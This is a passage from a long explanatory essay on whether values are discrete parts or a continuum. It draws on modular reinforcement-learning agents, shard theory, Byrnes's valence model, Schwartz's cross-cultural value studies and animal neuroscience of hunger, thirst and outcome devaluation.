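An invented example shows how vetoes can have this effect. On Monday the man has pepperoni and could swap it for mushroom, and on Tuesday he has mushroom and could swap it for pepperoni. The pepperoni member gains 1 from having its topping on Monday and 3 from having it on Tuesday. The mushroom member gains 3 from having its topping on Monday and 1 from having it on Tuesday. If each vetoes the swap it dislikes, both end up with 1, but if they agree to both swaps, both end up with 3. A committee that made such deals whenever it could would behave more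 and more like one agent with one ranking. Some decision theorists disagree with Wentworth's retraction and argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid choices that leave it worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been. Either way, the man's refusals to swap are weak evidence about how his values are organised.

### Four learners against one

Since choices alone don't reveal the parts, another approach is to build an agent with parts and see whether it behaves differently from one without them. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two simulated agents that had to keep four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, near a target. The agents moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different area. They received information about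 the nine squares around them and their four levels, which fell a little with each step. Every level began at 0.5, the target was 5, and each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

One agent was a single learner. Its reward for each step was the resulting drop in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where d_i is the distance of level *i* from its target. The other agent consisted of four learners, or modules. Each module received the same information but earned reward for one level only, equal to the drop in d_i². It estimated how much reward each possible move would eventually bring, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total across the four modules. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The team chose the settings that suited the single learner best and gave the same ones to the modular agent, which should have favoured the single learner if anything.

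Learning agents normally need a period of random moves to discover what is around them. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no random moves to do at least as well as the best single learners. The team suggests that exploitation by one module serves as exploration for another. When the water module prevails, the agent goes to places the food module would never have led it to, and the food module learns about them too.

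Halfway through a run, the team also fixed one level at 20 for the rest of the run. The modular agent kept the other three steady, while the single learner's other levels were disturbed and didn't clearly recover. This looks like clear evidence on whether one value can change while the others stay fixed, at least for agents of this kind.

The reward formula complicates it, though. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the square root. Suppose another level moves from 2 units off target to 1, while the remaining two are on target. The single learner's reward for this is normally 3 (√16 − √1), but with one level stuck it's about 0.03. The module for the level that moved earns 3 either way. By this formula the single learner lost nearly all its feedback, so it's unclear how much of its trouble came from having one learner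 instead of four. A single learner that received the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have been a fairer comparison. The formula matters less for the result about random moves, because no level was stuck so far from its target in that comparison.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, extended the comparison to a variety of environments. The modular agents again explored of their own accord and coped with changing conditions even as the number of competing needs increased. The team suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves".

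That is a reasonable hypothesis about why separate parts might be useful, but the simulations can't show that people have them. In the 2022 version, the designers fixed the number of needs at four and made each resource affect only one, so the experiment couldn't test how many there were. The needs are also closer to inborn drives than to learned values. A module for sugar would cover juice, soda and lollipops together, and nothing in the design corresponds to the boundary between honesty and loyalty.

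The modular agent's parts are also less separate than its name suggests. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the sub-agents as competing over which action to take. In the 2022 design, they compete only in that their estimates for each action are added together. Suppose the water module gives 6 points to going left, 1 to going right and 4 to going straight on, while the food module gives 1, 5 and 4. Going straight on has the highest total, 8, although neither module rates it highest. An observer who saw only the agent's path might think it came from a single judgement.

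### A spread of possible values

Pope argues against treating values as discrete. He thinks alignment researchers too often talk as if people had a hidden set of true values to discover, or as if a trained system pursued one goal in every situation. He expects learning systems to have something closer to a continuous distribution over possible values, which depends strongly on context and changes as the system encounters new situations.

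In this picture, each point in the space is a value. Pope calls a value a function, but deliberately leaves open what else it is and how a brain implements it. A point on the line in the earlier toy calculation was an occasion, whereas a point in Pope's space would be a whole curve of responses. The first row of that table would be one possible value, and the same row with 0.30 instead of 0.27 in the middle would be another value very close to it. The child would have a range of these values rather than a single one, and which ones were prominent would depend on how thirsty she was and who was with her.

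Pope supports this with the example of a three-layer neural network that learns from rewards. People usually call such a network one agent, but they could also call it three agents that pass messages to one another, without changing how it trains. He then supposes that training rewards only manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. In the extreme case, each layer specialises in one task, and credit assignment changes only the layer responsible. Rewards for manipulation would then never affect the layer that helps people, so that layer couldn't learn to value manipulation. Calling the layers three agents with different values would then be informative. In real networks, rewarded behaviours overlap and credit assignment is noisy, so Pope expects a smooth spread of specialisations.

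The first half of this example shows that relabelling a network changes nothing in it, but some ways of dividing the network may still be better than others. Someone could redraw the rooms on a plan of Simon's building without changing any temperatures, but heat would still cross some of the new lines faster than others. In Pope's extreme case, nothing crosses the walls between the layers. He expects real walls to leak, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the example how much they leak.

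A continuous space can still hold well-separated clusters. Pope's account relies on this, because he describes shards as dense regions of the distribution. If two equal bell-shaped clusters, each with standard deviation *w*, have centres 3*w* apart, the density halfway between them is about 64% of the density at the centres. If the centres are 6*w* apart, it's about 2%. Neither case has a sharp boundary, but counting the widely spaced clusters as two values would do little harm. Jan Kulveit, who had earlier described minds as having "agenty subparts", thought that Pope's shards were basically the same thing. By "agenty" he meant only that it helps to describe a part as if it had goals, which allows for fluid boundaries. So people can accept a continuum and still talk about parts, provided that the distribution is clustered enough.

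It's less clear what the distribution measures. When Pope describes it as a distribution over internal agents, the density at a point seems to reflect how much of the system implements that value. When he describes the values that people can introspect on at a given moment as samples from it, the density seems to be how often a value comes up. Neither is the same as how much weight the value would have in a decision. A mother may go for weeks without making a decision that affects whether her son survives, but she would still give up almost anything to save him. A distribution could therefore have two clusters by one measure and only one by another.

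Pope's view that values affect which plans come to mind suggests that psychologists could measure values by asking people for plans and counting the answers. In the AXRP interview, he describes an experimenter who punishes groups of beetles for breeding too fast. People's first thought is that the beetles will nobly restrain themselves, which is bad evolutionary biology but reveals something about what people find appropriate. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that what comes to mind also depends on what is easy and what people have done before. Pope's answer relied partly on endorsement, which sets values apart in everyday speech, but counting plans wouldn't show which tendencies people endorse.

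### A single mark for each thought

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, treats one evaluation as central to motivation. In the *Introduction* to his *Valence series*, he uses *valence* to mean a brain signal that determines whether the current thought stays. The signal is a single number, however complicated the thought is. If the valence of "I could open the window right now" is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If it's negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps going in one direction while the signal is good and otherwise tumbles into a new one.

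On this account, mixed feelings don't require a committee. Byrnes gives the example of going to the gym. The thought of keeping a New Year's resolution by going is appealing, and the thought of going to a loud, cold and smelly gym isn't. These are two thoughts, each with its own valence, and going to the gym has no valence apart from them. In *Valence & Normativity*, he proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its pieces, with weights that depend on attention:

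V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here v_i is the valence of piece *i* and a_i is its share of attention. Suppose the resolution has a valence of +4 and the noise has a valence of −3. If he gives 80% of his attention to the resolution and the rest to the noise, V is 2.6 and he goes. If he gives the resolution only 20%, V is −1.6 and he stays at home. His decision changes when the resolution has about 43% of his attention, even though both valences stay the same. Plato's patient could likewise make one evaluation at a time as his thoughts alternate between cold water and the anaesthetic.

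What people call values would then mostly be concepts that raise or lower the valence of thoughts containing them. Someone who likes the moon tends to like the idea of looking at it or visiting it. Byrnes calls such likings learned heuristics, because being for or against a broad concept isn't a judgement about any particular plan. "Religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket he bought at the Vatican, and few people would approve of everything the word covers. He also notes that people sometimes adjust the concept to fit their feelings, for instance by deciding that a bad example isn't really religion. If values get their boundaries from concepts, a child who learns the word "fizzy" may gain a new value.

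Byrnes prefers to use "values" for what people say when asked what their values are. This is narrower than a learned value in the sense used here, and he thinks such values may have little influence on behavior. For example, a smoker may like the idea of a cigarette but dislike the idea of being someone who wants one. When she talks about herself, her attention is on her dislike of the craving, so she sincerely says that she wants to quit. She still smokes when the packet is in front of her, because her attention is then on the cigarette. Attention and a single evaluation are enough to explain this, though an observer could mistake it for two people with opposite goals.

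The additive formula has an obvious problem, however. Suppose a woman likes summer and dislikes winter, so she's pleased when summer begins or winter ends, and sorry when winter begins or summer ends. If she gives each piece of a thought equal attention, no set of valences for "summer", "winter", "begins" and "ends" can produce these reactions. The four valences would have to add up to more than zero for both pleasant thoughts to come out positive, and to less than zero for both unpleasant ones to come out negative.

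Byrnes responds to cases like this by saying that concepts can be subtler than single words, so "the end of winter" could have a positive valence of its own. One reader objected that this explanation is ad hoc unless something determines in advance which concepts a person has. Byrnes replied that he hadn't justified the additive model and that the rest of the series relied on it very little. Byrnes's answer still matters for counting values, because if any combination of ideas can become a concept with its own valence, there is no natural limit to the list of a person's values.

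The claim that each thought gets one evaluation doesn't depend on addition, but behavior can hardly test it. Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. On this view, someone who does a thing she hates must have some motivation for it, even if only the prospect of getting it over with, so no choice she made could count against the claim. The further claim that the brain has a signal with the properties he describes could be false, and the evidence on it comes from neuroscience.

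Emotion Researcher's *Valence* describes Peter Carruthers's argument that a single brain system underlies valence in experiences as different as a toothache and a fear of flying. But that argument is about how pleasant or unpleasant experiences are, and Byrnes treats pleasantness as a separate signal from motivation. For example, a cold person who goes upstairs for a sweater may find the climb unpleasant but the plan motivating. A common scale for pleasure would therefore make a common scale for motivation more plausible, but would not establish it.

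### Observations that would tell them apart

A person has only one body, so any theory needs a stage where competing influences produce one action. Dulberg's modular agent has four separate learners and adds up their outputs to choose an action, so it has both separate parts and one overall judgement. The final choice is therefore poor evidence for distinguishing the three views.

Knowledge is a better test. Suppose the child is looking for juice and discovers that the kitchen door is locked. If she has subagents with private world models, she may fail to use this knowledge when she later plans to meet a friend in the kitchen. On Pope and Turner's account, she should use it at once. An experimenter would have to keep her mood the same on both occasions, because people remember unhappy events more easily when they're upset, and a memory lapse caused by a change in mood could look like a private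 world model.

The three views also differ on how far the child's aversion would spread after the bad can of soda described earlier. It should stop where a part ends if values are separate parts, or fade gradually from soda to fizzy juice to still juice if they form a continuum. In Byrnes's account, it could also spread between dissimilar things, because he thinks that when one thought often leads to another, the valence of the first moves towards that of the second. If thinking of a party always reminds the child of soda, parties should become less appealing too.

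Byrnes makes a similar prediction about people who dwell on their mixed feelings. Someone who keeps switching between thinking about the resolution and the noisy gym should find the resolution less motivating and the noise less unpleasant. Researchers could ask people to rate the resolution and the noise separately before and after several minutes of switching. With a committee whose members each learned from their own rewards, the ratings wouldn't change this way, because neither member would have received a new reward.

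Offering the child bribes would help to show whether the influences on her choices add up or whether some act as vetoes. If they add up, enough juice should persuade her to miss a friend's party, but no amount will if her liking for company acts as a veto. If she accepted, that would count against a veto, but a refusal would be hard to interpret because a slightly larger offer might have worked.

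Byrnes also predicts that a downward shift in the valence of every thought should look much like depression, and an upward shift like mania. If a person lost interest in food, friends and work at the same time, that would fit a single evaluation better than several independent parts. It wouldn't rule out separate parts, because one chemical change could affect them all at once.

The continuum view's most distinctive prediction is that a person's dispositions lack the gap between strong and weak interactions that Simon found in molecules. To test this, researchers would need to change many small dispositions one at a time and measure how much each change altered the others. If Pope is right about noisy credit assignment and overlapping rewards, they should find many effects between strong and weak.

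## What do studies of people's stated values show?

Psychologists mostly study values by asking people about them. The answers concern broad ideals such as tradition or success, so they can't show how a child's many small dispositions affect one another. But researchers have collected answers in more than 70 countries, and these show which ideals go together and which conflict.

Most of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He defines basic values as goals that guide a person's life across situations. His original ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature).

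Schwartz arranged these values in a circle, in roughly that order, so that universalism is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. Someone who gives up her job to sail round the world gets both excitement and independence. Values on opposite sides conflict, so the same trip makes her less secure. The circle has four broad sectors, which are openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism is on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

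### From answers to a map

The current questionnaire has 57 short portraits, three for each of 19 narrower values, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". People rate how similar each person portrayed is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Researchers then calculate the correlation *r* between the ratings for each pair of portraits, which is positive if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

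*Multidimensional scaling* turns these correlations into distances on a map. One simple conversion is

d = √(2(1 − r)).

Suppose benevolence has a correlation of 0.5 with universalism, 0 with stimulation and −0.5 with power. These invented figures give distances of 1.00, 1.41 and 1.73. A computer then looks for positions on a flat sheet that reproduce all the distances as closely as possible. It usually can't reproduce them exactly, and *stress* measures the mismatch:

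stress = √(Σ(m − d)² / Σm²),

where m is the distance between two items on the map, d is the distance their correlation calls for, and the sums run over all pairs. A perfect map has a stress of 0. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, mapped 48 items from nine countries with a stress of 0.19. They tried to match only the order of the distances, not their sizes, so the map is good evidence about which values are neighbours and weaker evidence about how far apart they are.

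The researchers then drew the boundaries between the dots themselves, bending the lines where necessary. They counted a value with three items as a separate region if they could join its items while enclosing at most one item from another value. By this standard, at least 17 of the 19 values were distinct in 80% of their 15 samples.

Some of this apparently strong support for 19 separate values comes from how the team wrote the questionnaire. Older versions used varied items to cover the whole range of each value, and some of those items also correlated with a neighbouring value. For the new version, the team defined each value more narrowly, wrote three similar items for it, and dropped nine of the 57 items because they fitted badly. Similarly, if someone chose 19 shades and painted three nearly identical chips of each, people's ratings of how alike the chips look would fall into 19 clusters,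 even though colours vary continuously.

### A division for convenience

By Schwartz's own account, the boundaries between neighbouring values are conventional, and he has never claimed that there are gaps between them. In 1992 he wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary." He added that a later theory might find discrete values that predict more, but he and his colleagues have since compared the values to the colour circle, in which each colour blends into the next. In 2012 they pointed out that studies using the ten values had all treated them as discrete and ignored this central assumption. They proposed a finer division into 19 values, which researchers can merge into ten, four or two to suit their purpose. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of personality research, also describes the 19 values as "non-discrete".

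Some conventional divisions are more useful than others, though. Universalism, for example, includes both caring about nature and tolerating people who are different. In an Italian sample, Schwartz and colleagues found that older people cared more about nature than younger people did (a correlation with age of 0.26) but less about tolerance (−0.13). An earlier Italian study that measured universalism as a whole had found a correlation with age of only 0.09. If universalism were a single quantity, two good measures of it should change with age in the same direction.

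The finer division also predicts opinions slightly better. The ten values explained 14.3% of the variation in how strongly people agreed that it's hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the 19 narrower values explained 16.5%. But this gives no reason to stop at 19. Concern for nature might divide again into concern for animals and concern for landscapes, and each might predict something the other doesn't.

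### The test in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the 19 values on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire. They used *confirmatory factor analysis*, which treats each value as a hidden quantity that influences the answers to its three items, and checks how well this reproduces the correlations between people's answers. They ran a separate model for each of the four sectors.

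The models for self-transcendence fitted almost everywhere. The models for openness and for conservation passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups on each of three standard measures of fit. The model for self-enhancement did worse, passing in only 22 groups on one measure until the researchers adjusted it for the groups where it had failed. Because each model covered only one sector, this analysis couldn't test the boundaries between neighbouring values in different sectors, such as benevolence and self-direction.

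The self-enhancement model tended to fit worse in less developed countries (the correlation between fit and the United Nations' Human Development Index was 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who live with scarcity and danger have less reason to distinguish between achievement, wealth and control over others. If they're right, the number of values in this part of the circle depends partly on where people live. Poor translations or unfamiliarity with questionnaires could also produce this pattern, but they would probably have made the self-transcendence models fit worse too.

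On the map of all the groups combined, the 19 values were in exactly the order the theory specified. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues expected universalism to be next to self-direction, but benevolence and universalism changed places in all 15 samples. By the time of the larger study, the theory's circle had benevolence next to self-direction, so the later result confirmed an order that the earlier data had suggested. The replication is still impressive. When Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group with the combined map, all 49 matched on the horizontal dimension and 40 matched on the vertical one, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match.

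Values in the same sector lay slightly closer together than values in different sectors, which is the closest these data come to an intrinsic division. Two larger gaps, on either side of conservation, would have been better evidence, but two new values now fill them. "Face", the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

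Humility shows why filling a gap on the map doesn't prove that an intermediate motive exists. Its three items were acceptably consistent with one another in only 4 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and colleagues think that people may be humble either out of concern for others or to comply with expectations. If half of a sample had one motive and half had the other, humility would correlate moderately with both sectors and end up between them, even if nobody had an intermediate motive.

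Other researchers' results also depend on the questionnaire. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 57-item version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and report that it consistently measured all 19 values (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, 2025). The European Social Survey uses a version with only 21 items. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues report that studies of its data could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs (*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, 2014). Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio compared Schwartz's theory with a rival that starts from 18 values and groups them into six types (*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 2018). Most of these researchers may be right, because a shorter questionnaire separates fewer values, but none of them has found a number of values that stays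 the same across different ways of asking.

### Promoting one value and measuring the rest

These results all come from comparing different people, which may not show how values are organised within one person. Suppose religious families teach both tradition and kindness, and other families emphasise both less. The two values would then correlate across people even if changing one never affected the other. To find out whether they are connected within a person, researchers have to change one value and see whether the other changes too.

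Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, did this with 175 students at Cardiff University. The students first ranked 16 values, four from each sector. Most then saw a made-up average ranking by Cardiff students, with the four values from one sector at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering description of people with such priorities, and wrote down why students might have those priorities. A control group did a memory exercise instead. Finally, everyone ranked 16 *different* values, again four from each sector. The table shows how many places the values in each sector moved on average, with plus signs for greater importance.

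| Sector promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

The effects are large. Promoting loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace moved forgiveness and social justice up by more than two places out of 16, and wealth and authority down by about as much. Openness and conservation hardly changed. The statistics reported for the whole pattern imply a partial η² of about 0.63, which means the pattern accounts for about 63% of the variation in the changes that the other effects in the analysis don't explain.

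Some of this follows from the use of rankings, because if some values go up, others have to go down. But a rise of 2.34 places in one sector could have been offset by an average fall of 0.78 places in each of the other three. In the experiment, almost the whole fall was in the opposite sector. The made-up rankings don't easily explain that either, since they put the opposite sector at about the same level as the two unrelated ones.

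The rise in similar values is weaker evidence of a connection. The self-transcendence description praised people who care about understanding, tolerance and everyone's welfare, so the students may have moved "broad-minded" and "social justice" up because they had just read praise of similar qualities. The experiment also can't show whether the changes lasted, because the students did the second ranking in the same session.

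In the table, self-enhancement falls as self-transcendence rises, and openness and conservation are opposed in the same way, but neither pair has much effect on the other. These could count as four values or as two dimensions with two ends each. If values have to be independent to count separately, two is the better count.

The experiment can't show whether there are boundaries between sectors, though, because it averaged the values within each sector. If values form a smooth circle, the effect should fade gradually with the angle from the promoted value. It might follow the cosine of the angle, so that a value 45 degrees away would move 71% as far as the promoted one and a value 90 degrees away wouldn't move at all. If the sectors are separate units, values just inside the border should move with the rest of their sector, while values just outside shouldn't move. An experimenter could test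 this by promoting only universalism and measuring each value separately.

Maio and colleagues also report effects on behavior. In one experiment, people exposed to words about achievement did better on a puzzle and were less helpful to the experimenter, while words about benevolence had the opposite effects. Priming experiments of this kind have often failed to replicate, so these results deserve less weight than the rankings.

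### Values that change together over the years

In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using four longitudinal studies that differed in country, language, time gap, questionnaire and participants' life circumstances. Compatible values tended to change in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. People whose lives had changed more also showed larger changes in their values, and age made little difference once the researchers took these life changes into account.

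Evidence from real changes in people's lives is more convincing than a ranking exercise, but it is harder to tell what caused their values to change. A new mother may start to care more about safety and family traditions. One value might have influenced the other, or the baby might have influenced both.

Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, asked people to rate the importance of values presented in pairs. Participants rated the second value faster when it was compatible with the first or opposed to it than when the two were unrelated, and similarity of meaning didn't explain the difference. Thinking about one value therefore seems to bring compatible and opposing values to mind. This supports a connection in memory, though hearing "hot" can also make a person think of "cold" without any motive connecting the two.

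Studies of children could show whether values begin as a blend and separate later, as Udell's account of early learning suggests. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues followed 7,126 young people in 13 samples from seven cultures, with average ages at the start between 6 and 18. They measured how well each participant's ratings fitted the usual circle. A boy who rates both power and equality as very important, for example, fits it badly. They found that this kind of poor fit, which they call incoherence, comes before change in values.

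This is useful because it concerns how values are organised within each child, and some children evidently depart from the average circle. It also suggests that a poor fit is often temporary. Children may feel the conflict between opposing values and resolve it. Another possible explanation is that some children answer carelessly, which would make their ratings incoherent and likely to differ the next time, so researchers need to separate careless answers from real conflicts. Neither explanation requires boundaries between values to appear with age, because a child's values could come to fit the circle better while remaining a continuum.

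### Would a test for categories settle it?

Psychologists use *taxometric* methods to test whether people differ in degree or in kind. In one version, researchers take three measures that should be higher in one kind of person than in the other. They sort people by the first measure, divide them into slices, and calculate the covariance of the other two measures (how much they vary together) within each slice. If there are two kinds of people, the covariance should peak in the slice where they are most evenly mixed.

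Suppose that committed environmentalists score 2 points higher than everyone else on both of the other measures, and that within each kind of person the two measures are unrelated. If a share *p* of a slice are environmentalists, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × 2 × 2.

It is 1.00 when they make up half of the slice and 0.36 when they make up a tenth. If commitment to the environment is a matter of degree, the curve should stay roughly level from slice to slice. Researchers then simulate both kinds of data and check which the real curve resembles more.

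In *Dimensions over Categories* (2020), Nick Haslam and colleagues reviewed 317 findings from taxometric tests, which compare how well categories and a continuum fit the data. Findings in favour of a continuum outnumbered those in favour of categories by about five to one. The review covered personality and mental disorders, among other things. Nobody seems to have published a taxometric test of Schwartz's values, but the results in other areas suggest that one would probably find a continuum.

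Such a test could show whether environmentalists are a distinct kind of person, but not whether one person's concern for nature is separate from her concern for justice. A population could vary smoothly in both concerns even if each had its own circuit in every brain. People could also fall into two distinct groups because of upbringing or politics, even if each person's values blended into one another. Haslam's review therefore gives little support to the idea that values form a continuum *within* a person, although it does give reason not to assume that a familiar label marks a category.

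### Ideals and other influences

Questionnaires also cover only some of a person's learned values in the broad sense used here. Schwartz restricts values to desirable goals that apply across situations, which leaves out most of the context-bound influences that shard theory starts from. A juice subshard that is active only at breakfast could never appear on his circle, even if it strongly affected what a child did every morning.

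People also want to look good when they rate their values, and they tend to think it desirable to find values important. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore gave the rating scale four options for "like me" and only two for "not like me". They also subtracted each person's average rating from all their ratings before drawing the map, so that someone who gives everything a 5 doesn't appear to value everything highly. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes values look slightly more opposed than they are, because each person's adjusted ratings must add up to zero. With 19 equally variable values, the subtraction alone makes the average correlation −1/18, or about −0.06. With only four, it would be −1/3, so anyone who finds that four broad values conflict should check how much of the conflict comes from the subtraction.

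People's honest answers about their values can differ from what motivates them. The smoker in Byrnes's example would sincerely rate health highly and then smoke a cigarette. Her answer is evidence of an ideal she endorses, which may be one of many real influences on her. The child who likes soda at parties and juice at breakfast would probably rate both pleasure and friendship as important, but those ratings wouldn't show whether her taste for sweet drinks is one liking or two.

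## What does the brain show?

Recordings from animals' brains, and the effects of damaging small parts of them, give better evidence than questionnaires about whether different likings share brain mechanisms. They suggest that the amount of sharing depends on the stage of motivation. Hunger and thirst start in separate groups of cells. What an animal learns about food and drink seems to end up in overlapping cells, where divisions are harder to find. Its actions are separate again, because it can't lick two spouts at once.

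### Separate cells for hunger and thirst

AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, drive hunger. Activating them makes a mouse eat much more. Different cells, in a small structure called the subfornical organ, respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. Activating those cells makes a mouse drink even if it has already had all the water it wants. In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, Fermani, Chang and colleagues (2025) report separate circuits for eating and drinking in the central amygdala as well.

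Two of the four tests therefore support a boundary between hunger and thirst, because experimenters can change one directly without affecting the other, and each has its own mechanism. But both are inborn needs, not learned values, and hunger itself may have parts. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports that AgRP neurons track how much an animal needs food, while a neighbouring group of neurons tracks how motivated it is to get it.

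Experience ties a need to particular things. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters activated AgRP neurons, which serve hunger in general, shortly before offering mice a food. A single pairing made the mice overeat that food later. Free access to the same food beforehand abolished the effect, but free access to a different food didn't, so the neurons' activity had left the mice with an appetite for that food in particular.

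### A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty

Aristotle asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would be unable to choose between food and water. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice that choice. They deprived 15 mice of food and water, held each mouse's head still, and put two spouts within reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. One smell meant that both were available, and the mouse got whichever one it licked toward first. Another smell meant that neither was available. Each session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse wanted no more of either.

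The mice kept choosing the same thing for a while and then suddenly switched. This matched none of the three simple strategies the team considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the stronger need (and so alternating regularly once the two were equal), or choosing at random each time. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time. The fitted chance of ending a run at any given choice was about 6%, which makes the average run about 16 choices long, compared with two if each choice were a coin toss.

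A mouse's relative need for food and water affected which it chose, but its previous choice predicted the next one better. The team also activated the thirst cells for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The same stimulation sometimes made a mouse switch to water, but at other times the mouse kept eating. When a mouse switched, it kept preferring water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

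To see what sustained these runs, the team recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the hypothalamus and midbrain. They concentrated on the last second before each smell, when the mouse didn't yet know whether anything would be available. About 20% of the neurons already carried information about the mouse's next choice. These neurons were spread across many regions, and most also carried other information, such as how full the mouse was. The brain had two sets of cells for detecting hunger and thirst, but the goals of pursuing food and pursuing water were different patterns of activity in a widely scattered population, not two separate centres.

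Richman and colleagues model this as a ball rolling about on a landscape with a food well and a water well. The ball's position *x* stands for the current state of the population, and it moves according to

dx/dt = −a∇U(x) + b × noise.

Here U is the height of the landscape, so the first term pushes the ball downhill, and the second adds noise that jostles it at random. The constants *a* and *b* set the strength of each. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. The ball usually stays where it is, but occasionally the noise carries it over the ridge. If *b* is too large relative to *a*, the animal keeps changing its mind, and if it's too small, the animal gets stuck.

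The model also fits data the team didn't build it to explain. It implies that the longer a mouse waits between choices, the more likely it is to switch, even if its needs haven't changed, and the mice behaved that way. In the model, the ball is near the ridge just before a switch, so the recordings should predict the next choice less well then, and they did.

The two goals are therefore fairly distinct, but the boundary between them isn't strict. The brain spends most of its time in one of two states, one for each goal, and crosses quickly between them. This is better evidence for two clusters in a continuous space than anything in the questionnaire data, but it concerns only what a mouse is *currently pursuing*, and a mouse that is pursuing food is still thirsty.

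### Working less for one food

Experimenters use *outcome devaluation* to study what an animal has learned about particular rewards. A rat learns that one lever earns food pellets and another earns sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat as many pellets as it likes for an hour and returns it to the levers, which now deliver nothing. If the rat mostly neglects the pellet lever, it must know what each lever used to produce and take into account how much it wants that now. It can't be learning during the test that pellets have become less appealing, because neither lever delivers anything. The child's bad can of soda is a devaluation too, and Johnson, Gallagher and Holland (2009), in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Critical*, mention pairing a food with a toxin as the alternative to letting the animal eat its fill.

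Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, ran this test on rats with damage to one of two parts of the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Rats with an intact amygdala and rats with damage to the *central nucleus* pressed less for whichever food they had just eaten. Rats with damage to the *basolateral amygdala* pressed both levers about equally. Yet when they were simply offered food, they ate less of the kind they'd just had, like the other rats, so they could still tell the foods apart and get tired of one. Balleine, Killcross and Dickinson (2003), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Basolateral Amygdala on Instrumental Conditioning*, had found that rats with this damage can still learn to work for food. The rats seem to have lost the connection between an action and the current worth of the particular food it brings.

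In a second experiment, Corbit and Balleine taught rats to press two levers for two different foods. Separately, the rats learned that three sounds predicted three foods, one of which neither lever had produced. The team then played the sounds while the rats could press a lever but earn no food. If a sound made a rat press more for the food that sound predicted, the effect was specific. The sound for the third food could only excite the rat in a general way, because neither lever produced that food.

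| Rats | Sound for a food that a lever had earned | Sound for the third food |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala intact | More pressing for that food | More pressing |
| Basolateral amygdala damaged | No specific effect | More pressing |
| Central nucleus damaged | More pressing for that food | No clear effect |

This pattern is a *double dissociation*, because each kind of damage abolishes one effect and spares the other. One kind of damage alone might only show that one effect is more fragile, so the double dissociation is much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms. *Triggering Avoidance* found a similar pattern in people without brain damage. In its experiment with unpleasant outcomes, specific cues changed which response people made but not how forcefully they made it, and general cues did the reverse.

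However, the separation is between knowing *which* reward is coming and being stirred up by the prospect of *some* reward, not between two values. The same damage spoiled the specific effect for every food the levers earned, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a rat's liking for pellets and its liking for sugar water have separate mechanisms. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because a lesion destroys all the neurons in an area, including any that were intermingled but did different jobs. For example, Fermani and colleagues report separate eating and drinking circuits in the central amygdala, whose role looks entirely general in the table.

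Corbit and Balleine also point out that the specific effect may not be motivational. In other experiments, a sound still prompted rats to press a lever for a food after experimenters had devalued the food. The sound may just remind the rat of the food, which reminds it of the lever, much as a jingle can remind someone of a brand they don't want to buy.

### A hated lever becomes attractive

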